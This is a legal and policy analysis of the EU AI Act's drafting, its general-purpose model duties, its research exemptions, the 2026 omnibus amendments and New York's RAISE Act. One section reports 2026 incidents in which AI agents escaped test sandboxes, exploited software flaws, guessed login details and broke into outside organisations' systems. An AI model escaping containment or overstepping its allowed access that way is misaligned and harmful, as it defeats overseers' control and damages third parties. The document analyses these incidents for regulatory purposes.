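A company that brought its release forward by three months thus gained about two years, because it may sell the older model until August 2027 without the evaluations and incident reports required of a newer competitor. Such transition periods are common in product law, which seldom forces manufacturers to redo finished products immediately. They suit AI models less well, because the Act also covers harm from a model's use, which continues after release.

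According to DataGuidance, the fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and only the Commission can enforce these rules.

### What the law left to the code of practice

Some governments had asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but the law contains binding rules and provides for codes of practice that explain how to follow them. Under the presidency's paper of 28 November, a company that followed an approved code was presumed to comply with the law. The draft of 6 December reserved that presumption for companies that followed official European standards. Until such standards exist, companies may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, and the published law keeps this weaker wording.

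The wording of the cybersecurity duty barely changed between the late drafts and the published Act. On 28 November 2023 it was an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the draft of 6 December and the published Article 55 use practically the same phrase. A company could not learn from any of these versions whether to prepare for an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

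The January recital named dangers including accidental leaks, theft of the model and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggested securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The independent experts' third draft of the code, in March 2025, used the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop well-resourced criminal groups and insiders. Under Commitment 6 of the final code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory instead defines its own security goal, against which the Commission will judge it. The goal must cover a similar range of attackers, namely insiders and outside attackers without state backing.

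The code was also late. The draft of 6 December would have required it nine months before the rules applied, while the published law required it three months before, by 2 May 2025. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the code appeared on 10 July, which left companies 23 days before the rules applied. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office acknowledged that signatories might need more time, particularly for the cybersecurity measures.

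Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Meta refused and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's website lists 21 companies, including Anthropic, and lists xAI separately.

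Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, because a code that brings lower fines is not entirely voluntary. But Meta did not break the law by refusing to sign, and non-signatories may show compliance in other ways.

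Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't meet their duties. A signatory that released a model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations in September 2025 can point to its security goal under Commitment 6 and the measures it took to meet that goal. A company that did not sign has to convince the Commission that its protection is "adequate", a word the negotiators chose in November 2023 but did not define.

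## The exclusion of AI models not yet on the market

The AI Act requires companies to provide "adequate" protection only for the models it covers, and three clauses exclude much of what happens before a model's release. In 2026 these clauses became the main legal obstacle to action against OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents escaped from tests at both companies and broke into other organisations' computers. Negotiators had most of the wording in their table two weeks before the deal, so late drafting does not explain the clauses.

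### The three clauses and their recitals

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", such as a university's model for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Article 2(8), which matters more to companies, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

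Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model and excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". During that phase, such a model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the duties for general-purpose AI models do not apply to it.

Two recitals explain the clauses but differ on how far the exclusions reach. Recital 25 bases them on the freedom of science and extends them to research aimed at a product, but it keeps other AI systems within the Act when people merely use them as research tools. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models "should apply once" the models are on the market, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also limits the exception in the definition to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, a restriction that the article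 lacks.

### When the wording entered

| Text | Systems built only for science | Research and testing before release | General-purpose models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | No exclusion | No exclusion | No rules for these models |
| Council's mandate, December 2022 | Outside the Act | All research and development on AI systems outside the Act, before or after release | No clause |
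| Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | No clause | Outside the Act until release, on condition that the work respects fundamental rights and EU law | No clause |
| Four-column document, 24 November 2023 | Outside the Act, now including models | Outside the Act until release, with a separate duty to respect EU law | Not yet drafted |
| Presidency's paper, 28 November 2023 | Not part of the paper | Not part of the paper | Research "activities" before release not covered |
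| January 2024 text | As on 24 November | As on 24 November, now also for research on models | Models used for such activities not covered |
| Published law, July 2024 | Article 2(6), the same | Article 2(8), the same | Article 3(63), the same |

Talks on the Act's scope had failed in early October, but the two exclusions in Article 2 were close to final when the Council of the European Union circulated the table of 24 November. In that table, officials had marked both exclusions green, for the politicians to confirm.

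The table lists the Council's mandate as the origin of the clause on testing, but most of the wording is Parliament's, including "testing", the time limit and the exception for real-world conditions. The Council had wanted to exclude all research and development on AI systems, with no time limit, so Parliament narrowed the exemption considerably. The labels in these tables are therefore weak evidence of who asked for a clause.

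Parliament lost two safeguards during the negotiations. Its mandate exempted testing "provided that" the work respected fundamental rights and EU law, so a company that broke the law during a test could arguably lose the exemption. In the November table, respect for EU law is a separate duty, and breaching it no longer affects the exemption. Parliament had also wanted to let the Commission specify the exemption by secondary legislation "to prevent its existing and potential abuse", with guidance from the AI Office. The published law does not give the Commission this power. Either safeguard would have made the Commission's task in 2026 easier.

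The exception in the definition of a general-purpose model is slightly newer. A law firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge (2023), quoted the definition that the Commission circulated on 19 November, and the quoted text has no sentence on research. The presidency's paper of 28 November, another note by the Council of the European Union, includes one. Unless the blog shortened the definition, somebody added the exception in the nine days between.

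Drafters changed the exception again before the end of January. In the November paper it applied to research "activities", so a model under test was still a general-purpose model. In the January text it applies to the models themselves, which makes it a little wider. Recital 97 was also added after the November paper, which has no recital on the subject. The change and the recital may date from the last days of the trilogue or from the technical meetings that followed. The sentence on models with systemic risk, which is the most useful one to regulators, was also added at this late stage.

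The Council's December 2023 press release on the deal mentioned that the Act would not apply to systems used only for research and innovation, but it did not mention the broader exclusion for testing before systems reach the market. Parliament's press release mentioned neither exclusion.

### Regulating products or laboratories

Besides the freedom of science, the main reason for the exclusions is that the AI Act is a product law. A recital in the January draft that Schoenherr passed on places the Act within the EU's New Legislative Framework, the common model for rules on goods such as toys and machinery. Under that model, a manufacturer must meet the requirements when the product reaches the market. Other laws, such as those on safety at work, mostly cover prototypes still in the workshop.

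There is also a practical argument for the exclusion, since a developer cannot show that a model passes its safety tests before running them, and full documentation for every experimental model would burden universities and small firms that may never sell anything.

Critics object that this approach assumes a product can harm outsiders only after it is released. An AI agent with internet access can do so during a test. A company can also use a model internally long before anyone else can buy it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this "internal deployment", meaning that only the provider that developed a model has access to it. Apollo considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of such a model, and potentially one of the most worrying.

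The EU does not regulate only what is on the market. It has long regulated laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms, whether or not they sell anything. But those rules are in separate legislation on laboratories, and the AI Act has no comparable chapter.

### The escapes of 2026

The Next Web reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

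The European Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect two days later. In September Google reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

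Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required. The Commission therefore reads the Act as covering at least some tests, since otherwise no report would have been due.

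Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered external evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily were insufficient.

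In September, lawyers and researchers were already debating whether the Act covers models still in testing. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the same question was unresolved in the Commission's inquiries. The week before, independent experts who advise the AI Office had warned Virkkunen that many lab incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article. The exemption matters here because a company with no duty to report a failed test can keep it quiet.

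### The case against coverage

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes by itself.

The definitions support him. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge. Recital 97 gives downloads and programming interfaces as examples. When a model breaks into a company's servers, nobody has supplied it to anyone.

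"Putting into service" is slightly wider because it includes a provider's own use. But that use must be in the EU and for the system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The term also refers to AI systems, while the duties at issue concern models.

The Act could also apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. Parliament's mandate covered only output "intended" for use in the EU, so accidental use there would not have counted. The negotiators dropped that word from the article, though a recital still contains it. But the article would apply only the rules on AI systems, not those on general-purpose models, and Article 2(8) could still exclude the test.

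The remedies are also designed for models on the market. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which achieves little if the model was never put on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

### The case for coverage

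The Commission does not claim authority over ordinary testing. One of its officials told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

This line is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the text. "Impact" on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, not a way of placing a model on the market. A model must also count as a general-purpose model before the systemic-risk rules apply to it.

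The Commission has a better argument in the providers' duties. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until they retire the model. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address risks from a model's "development". The presidency's paper of 28 November referred only to placing on the market, putting into service and use. The draft of 6 December added development, so the negotiators widened this duty about a week after the sentence on research appeared in the definition.

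Lawmakers did not explain how the exclusion fits with the duty to assess risks from a model's development. On the narrow reading, once a company releases a model, its risk assessment must also cover how it developed the model. On the wide reading, the duties apply during development even if the company never releases the model. The word "always" in Recital 97 supports the wide reading, and other recitals refer to risks along a model's entire lifecycle. But a recital cannot override an article, and Recital 97 also ties the duties to the market. The published law also lacks two definitions that would have helped the Commission: the Council's definition of the "life cycle" of an AI system, which began with design, and Parliament's definition of "large training runs".

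Others rely on the distinction between testing a model and using it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to bring internal deployment within Article 2(1), then tests them against the research exceptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope. For instance, an internal model that writes code for a company's chatbot is used for more than research. Under Recital 97, a model is exempt from the duties only if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

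This argument is stronger for everyday internal use than for an evaluation, which is literally testing. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help either, since the Act defines such tests as ones that a provider deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

The case may therefore depend on whether each model was on the EU market. Article 2(8) protects testing only until release, so a company cannot rely on it when testing a model already on sale in the EU. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the Commission could apply the duties to it without relying on a theory about escapes. Euronews described the incidents as taking place before the models reached that market. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. The wording favours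 OpenAI for that model, and the Commission would have to persuade the EU's courts to give the duties priority over the exclusion.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice. The code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, commits companies to reassess risks after serious incidents. Pandit also wants regulators to clarify what they can demand, such as limits on a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem. Such limits would address the cause of the escapes more directly than a recall.

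### The state of the inquiries in December 2026

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had asked both companies for more detail on the breaches, including whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

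People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Treating them this way may also make a fine easier to impose. The attacks on Hugging Face and the three other organisations came before the year without fines ended on 2 August 2026, but an inadequate risk assessment may have continued past that date.

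Refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied, so the Commission can learn a lot about how they contain their models before any court rules on the exemption.

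## The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

The EU began to revise the AI Act before most of it applied. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law known as the AI omnibus, "omnibus" being the EU's word for a law that changes several others at once. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The negotiators had to finish before that date, or the original duties would take effect.

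Parliament and the Council changed the proposal to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, narrow the range of products whose AI counts as high-risk, and remove machinery from the Act's direct scope. Leaked drafts show that most of this wording dates from the weeks before the deal, so the drafting after the announcement mattered much less than it had after the December 2023 deal.

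### Mandates and a failed trilogue

The ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, the day of the first trilogue. According to a restricted Council note of 17 April that Table.Media obtained, the politicians had given their staff "a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal", and technical meetings settled most of it over the next three weeks. The Cypriot presidency considered the results compatible with the Council's mandate but asked the ambassadors to confirm this on 22 April.

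Five questions remained for the second trilogue on 28 April.

| Open question | Council | Parliament | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | In favour | In favour | Ban on both |
| AI in regulated products | Keep it under the AI Act | Leave it to the law for each product | Only machinery moves |
| Supervision of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model | AI Office only | National authorities may step in if the office does nothing | AI Office only, with exceptions; it must answer national requests within four months |
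| Deadline for older generative systems to mark their output as artificial | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for governments to set up a supervised test environment | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |

The hardest question was about products. Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, such as those on lifts, toys or medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B covers aircraft and other sectors where only a few articles of the Act apply, and manufacturers must meet comparable requirements only once the sector's own rules include them. Parliament wanted to move every law from Section A to Section B.

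The presidency found no support for this among the governments. It warned that the sectors concerned would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". It instead offered a package that would narrow the definition of "safety component", let the Commission lift requirements that a product law already covers, and have the Commission explain how to combine the two sets of procedures. The package would also confirm that manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure and need not manage risks that the AI does not affect.

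The note listed three additions that the ambassadors might accept if Parliament wanted more: joint standards for the AI Act and product laws, a clarification of which risks count, and the transfer of some laws to Section B, "for example the Machinery Regulation".

The trilogue of 28 April failed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to Annex I. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported that Henna Virkkunen of the Commission was still "very confident" about the next meeting on 6 May. The deal that followed contains all three additions. The August deadline probably strengthened Parliament's position, since the governments had asked for a quick agreement in February.

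Two details of the April package changed before publication. The final text drops the sentence on risks that the AI does not affect and keeps the old wording of Article 9, on risk management. It also uses delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto, to switch off overlapping requirements, instead of the implementing acts in the April package, which they cannot veto.

### From the deal to the *Official Journal*

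The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, shortly after four in the morning. This time a text existed almost immediately. According to the Austrian parliament's register, the EU Council dated its compromise text for the ambassadors that same day. The Council's negotiating table from the evening of 8 May runs to 228 pages and is labelled "Version for finalization". It still contains a stray comment marker and several broken sentences, but its recitals have agreed wording. The Bavarian business association vbw put a copy on its website.

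Lawyers advised their clients before they had the full text of the amendments. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* noted that it was not yet available. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 8 May, reported a clear timetable for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics, education and employment. That was accurate, but a manufacturer could not learn from this kind of announcement whether its product's software would still count as high-risk.

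The ambassadors approved the agreement on 13 May, six days after the deal. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) gave 2 June as the expected date of a committee vote. On 16 June Parliament adopted the law in the wording that the *Official Journal* later printed, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). MEPs therefore did not need a corrigendum like the one that replaced the whole AI Act in April 2024. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

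Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* summarises the 13 May version. It matches the published law on the main points.

| Subject | Text of 13 May | Published law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring or credit | Duties from 2 December 2027 | The same |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Sexual images | Ban on making realistic intimate material without consent, and on making child sexual abuse material | The same |
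| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Firms must support it but need not guarantee a level | The same |

The lawyer-linguists did change the title. On 8 May it named two laws to be amended, the AI Act and the regulation on civil aviation. The title of the text that Parliament adopted in June also named the Machinery Regulation. Officials probably did not add the machinery exemption after the ambassadors' vote, though the titles alone might suggest it, because the April note had already proposed the transfer. The title does not show when officials drafted the accompanying changes to the machinery law itself.

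### The ban on AI that makes sexual images

In June, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, wrongly put the ban first in its list of provisions that "were not part of any institution's pre-trilogue mandate". The table of 8 May has one recital on the ban in Parliament's column and three in the Council's, and press reports from March had also placed the ban in both mandates.

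The mistake has two possible explanations. The alert compared the outcome with the Commission's proposal, which had no such ban. The table is also easy to misread, because it marks Parliament's recital as deleted and puts the agreed text further down, beside the Council's. The alert cites the ban as Article 5(1)(ha), but the published law has it in points (ba) and (bb), so the firm was probably working from an earlier version.

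The negotiators did rewrite the ban. The recitals in the table show how.

| | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Agreed text, 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Realistic sexual images and videos of an identifiable person | The same kind of material, plus child sexual abuse material | Both, now expressly including audio |
| Systems | Those that generate or alter it | Those "capable of" generating, manipulating or reproducing it | Those that generate or manipulate it |
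| Safeguards that keep a general image generator legal | "Effective" | "Effective" | "Reasonable and adequate" |
| Proof of consent | Not mentioned | For instance, a logged-in user and controlled uploads | Means that suit the way the system is distributed |

The published law keeps the agreed version. It bans selling a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also bans selling a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent this.

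"Reasonable and adequate" is closer to "effective" than it sounds, because under the recital measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The final text also omits the Council mandate's explanation that a result still counts as reproducible if users need special prompts or repeated attempts to get it. This omission may matter more, because it gives a company whose filter fails once in fifty attempts more room to argue that the failure is not reproducible. The recital still requires the company to anticipate foreseeable ways around the filter.

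Recital 12 defines "intimate parts" and "realistic", which Article 5 leaves undefined, so the recital largely decides which depictions count. For example, if somebody gives an image generator a photograph of a colleague who has not consented, whether the resulting image counts depends largely on those definitions.

| Request | Does the picture count? | Reason in the recital |
|---|---|---|
| Show her naked | Yes | It realistically depicts the intimate parts of an identifiable person |
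| Show her naked on the moon | Yes | The body must look real, but the setting need not |
| Show her in a bikini | No | Her intimate parts stay covered |
| Draw her as a naked cartoon figure | No | Cartoonish depictions are outside the ban |
| Brighten a nude photograph of her that already exists | No | The change does not expose more of her |
| Remove the underwear from an existing photograph | Yes | The change exposes more of her |

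The bikini case is the most contestable, because such a picture can humiliate someone too. The recital leaves it to other laws, such as those on privacy and a person's right to their own image. The ban on use also covers only "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for private, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo therefore does not break the AI Act, although the company that sells the app does. He may well commit a crime under national law.

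The Council's mandate already included the explanation of realism, but the negotiators added the list of body parts and most of the exceptions during the talks. After 8 May the lawyers corrected misprints and split up the long recitals. One correction may have changed the meaning. A misplaced bracket in the table made medical applications look exempt even without the patient's consent. The published sentence lists them among the uses that either expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent. The negotiators almost certainly meant this, because the next clause makes an exception for patients who cannot consent, which would be unnecessary if medical applications were exempt regardless of consent.

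Another recital allows testers to check whether a system produces child sexual abuse material, where national law recognises a defence for such testing. No similar passage covers testing with images of adults, so a careful tester would use volunteers or invented faces. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### What counts as a safety component

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a "safety component" of one, and an outside body has to assess that product. Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered the health and safety of people or property.

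The new law keeps both but specifies that a component has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Article 6 now also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

A passenger lift illustrates the difference.

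| AI in the lift | 2024 definition | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the doors when it detects a person between them | Safety component | Safety component |
| Chooses which cabin to send, to shorten waiting times | Arguable | Not a safety component |
| Saves energy by adjusting the motor, but could brake dangerously if it failed | Safety component | Safety component |

The change mainly benefits systems like the one that chooses the cabin. For the energy-saving system, much depends on whether the manufacturer looks honestly at what could go wrong. Recital 7 explains at length that the provider determines the intended purpose, and does not discuss failures. The explanation begins with "First", but no second point follows, either in the table of 8 May or in the published law. Perhaps somebody meant to write a passage on failures, or cut one. A company that reads only the recital could conclude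 that its own description of the product settles the matter, but under the article it does not.

One late change favoured safety by widening the recital's explanation of a safety function. On 8 May the explanation mentioned only risks to "persons". By 18 June, in the text printed as the European Union's *Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), it referred to persons or property, as the published article does. Without the change, the explanation might not have covered a system meant only to protect a building from fire damage. The change looks like a correction, because another sentence of the recital already mentioned property on 8 May.

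A&O Shearman also lists this provision among those found in neither mandate, but it attributes both the exclusion of convenience features and the exception for dangerous failures to Parliament. The Council's April note confirms that Parliament had proposed changes to Article 6. Negotiators added the rewritten definition and its recital during the talks, and these have no counterpart in either mandate.

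The published recital gives clarity as the reason for the new definition. In April the presidency had told the ambassadors that the purpose was "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". These descriptions can both be true, since a clearer definition may also be narrower, but the public would not learn from the recital that the change was meant to reduce that number.

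### Machinery

The published law moves the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines such as industrial robots, from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for other products.

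A company that builds a robot arm with a camera to detect people nearby would have to follow one law instead of two. If the Commission does its work on time, the robot still has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The company must also run a quality system, keep logs, monitor the robot after the sale and report serious incidents.

However, the list of duties that the Commission must carry over leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to supervise them. A factory that buys the robot has duties under workplace safety law that may largely overlap with those in Article 26, but the new law does not require the Commission to check this.

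The timing is a greater risk. The AI Act no longer covers the robot directly, even if the replacement rules don't exist yet, so a delay at the Commission would leave it without either set of AI rules. The deadline is there "to avoid a legal gap", according to the recital. But the standards and guidance for the AI Act were also late, which was the main reason for the omnibus. In April the presidency objected to Parliament's wider plan because it would exempt whole sectors for the foreseeable future, and the same objection applies to machinery on a smaller scale.

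Germany's large machine-building industry gave it an obvious interest in the exemption, but there is little public evidence that it asked for one. The presidency attributed its April compromises to suggestions from "some delegations", which it did not name. On 13 May, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) cited government sources saying that Germany had hoped for more improvements but would approve the result. This is consistent with Germany having wanted more industries to leave Section A, but the sources could equally have meant something else.

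For the remaining products, A&O Shearman is right that Parliament's plan did not survive in its original form. The Commission may instead limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own law provides equivalent or better protection. This mechanism was in neither mandate, so the firm's claim holds here. The presidency had presented it to the ambassadors before the failed trilogue, so staff did not invent it after the deal.

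### What the delay does to an unchanged duty

The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. For systems in areas such as hiring, credit or policing, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

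Most of these duties are worded as before. A provider must still manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. But the postponement has a lasting effect because it also moves the cut-off date in Article 111(2), which exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly.

Take a program that ranks job applicants for private employers and never changes significantly.

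| First sold in | Under the original dates | Under the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| May 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

Under the old dates, the Act would have protected an applicant whom the 2027 program rejects in 2031, but under the new dates it does not. According to a recital, selling one unit before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has a good reason to sell one copy by November 2027. Software changes often, so many programs will lose the exemption within a few years, but the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant enough to end it.

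The omnibus did not change the end date of the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which is still 2 August 2030. The postponed duties include the rule on police searches of recorded footage. A police force that buys its software before December 2027 apparently has until August 2030 before the Act requires it to ask a judge or another authority to approve a search. Forces that bought theirs before August 2026 already had that long.

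People still have some protection when a duty is postponed. The GDPR and the laws against discrimination already apply to the hiring program. But its developer does not yet have a duty to test it for such problems before selling it or to keep records of how it works, and the lack of tests and records will make it harder for a rejected applicant to prove anything.

### The argument over simplification

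The strongest argument for the delay is that the system for showing compliance was not ready. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product rules by following harmonised standards, detailed technical documents that turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a tester can measure. The standards for the AI Act were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that certify some products. Without the standards, a small manufacturer would have had to guess what the law required, pay for documentation and perhaps redo it later. A manufacturer that needed a certificate might have found nobody able to issue one.

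The omnibus was also a political response to EU leaders, who in 2024 had called for action on two reports by former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta's on the single market and Mario Draghi's on Europe's competitiveness. According to the recitals, the amendments lower the burden "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Critics can point to the exemption for older systems, which is hard to reconcile with that sentence. Late standards justify postponing the requirements that depend on them, but a company doesn't need a standard to keep logs or assign someone to supervise a system. The delay also rewards those who prepared least, including the governments that had not set up their authorities in time.

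In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies supported the aim of streamlining the Act but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to a timeline on Mondaq. Parliament and the Council then restored some protections that the Commission had wanted to loosen. The Commission's proposal would have let companies use sensitive data to look for bias in any AI system where this was "necessary". The adopted law requires strict necessity and attaches a list of safeguards.

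The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they consider harmless. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. A company that decides its hiring software poses no significant risk must still enter it in the EU database, where a regulator can find it and ask the company for its reasons.

The amendments weakened the duty on AI literacy. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Council wanted to replace this duty with encouragement, while Parliament wanted to keep an obligation on companies. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and a short course that teaches very little can meet that requirement.

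### What the Commission still has to write

Much of the law's effect depends on texts that the Commission will write after publication.

| Commission act | Deadline | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts on overlapping product laws | 2 August 2027 | Which AI Act requirements no longer apply to which products |
| Guidelines on combining AI Act and product procedures | 1 August 2027 | How far existing risk and quality systems are enough |
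| Guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 September 2027 | What providers should track |
| Delegated acts on machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | The AI requirements for machines |

The omnibus also stops the Commission from making a monitoring template compulsory and from approving codes of practice for general-purpose models through a formal act. The Commission now only assesses whether those codes are adequate.

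According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification and transparency around the time the final law appeared. The classification guidelines will matter to the lift manufacturer because they can explain what the recital left out about components that become dangerous when they fail.

Parliament and the Council can each veto the delegated acts, within three months for the overlapping requirements and two months for machinery. They can extend either period once by the same length, but can only accept or reject an act as a whole. If they receive the machinery act in the summer of 2028 and reject it as too weak, robots would have no AI requirements when the duties for other products begin.

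## New York's frontier AI law and the White House accord, 2025 to 2026

In the EU, legislators vote after the negotiators have announced their deal. In New York, the legislature often passes a complete bill first, and the governor negotiates its content with legislators months later. The state publishes the bill as passed, so readers have a firmer baseline for comparison with the final text than they usually get in the EU.

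### Chapter amendments

A governor of New York can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it. Governors get around this with *chapter amendments*, named for New York's practice of numbering each year's laws as chapters. The governor tells the sponsors and legislative leaders what changes she wants. If they agree, she signs the bill as it stands, and they introduce a second bill with the changes. These range from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions" of what the legislature approved, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

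The governor's signature turns the original text into law. The legislators' promise to amend that text binds them only politically, so if they broke the promise, the unamended law would remain. Her main protection is that they will want her signature on other bills.

The timing rules also favour the governor. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that she has 10 days to act on a bill after requesting it if the legislature is in session, and 30 days otherwise. If she does nothing by the end of the year, the bill fails. Legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive it until 9 December, according to *New York S 6953* in the legislative database PolicyRisk. She signed it 10 days later.

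The RAISE Act deals with "frontier" models, the most capable AI models, and the disasters they might help cause. According to a summary on the New York State Senate's website, the act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had pointed to OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

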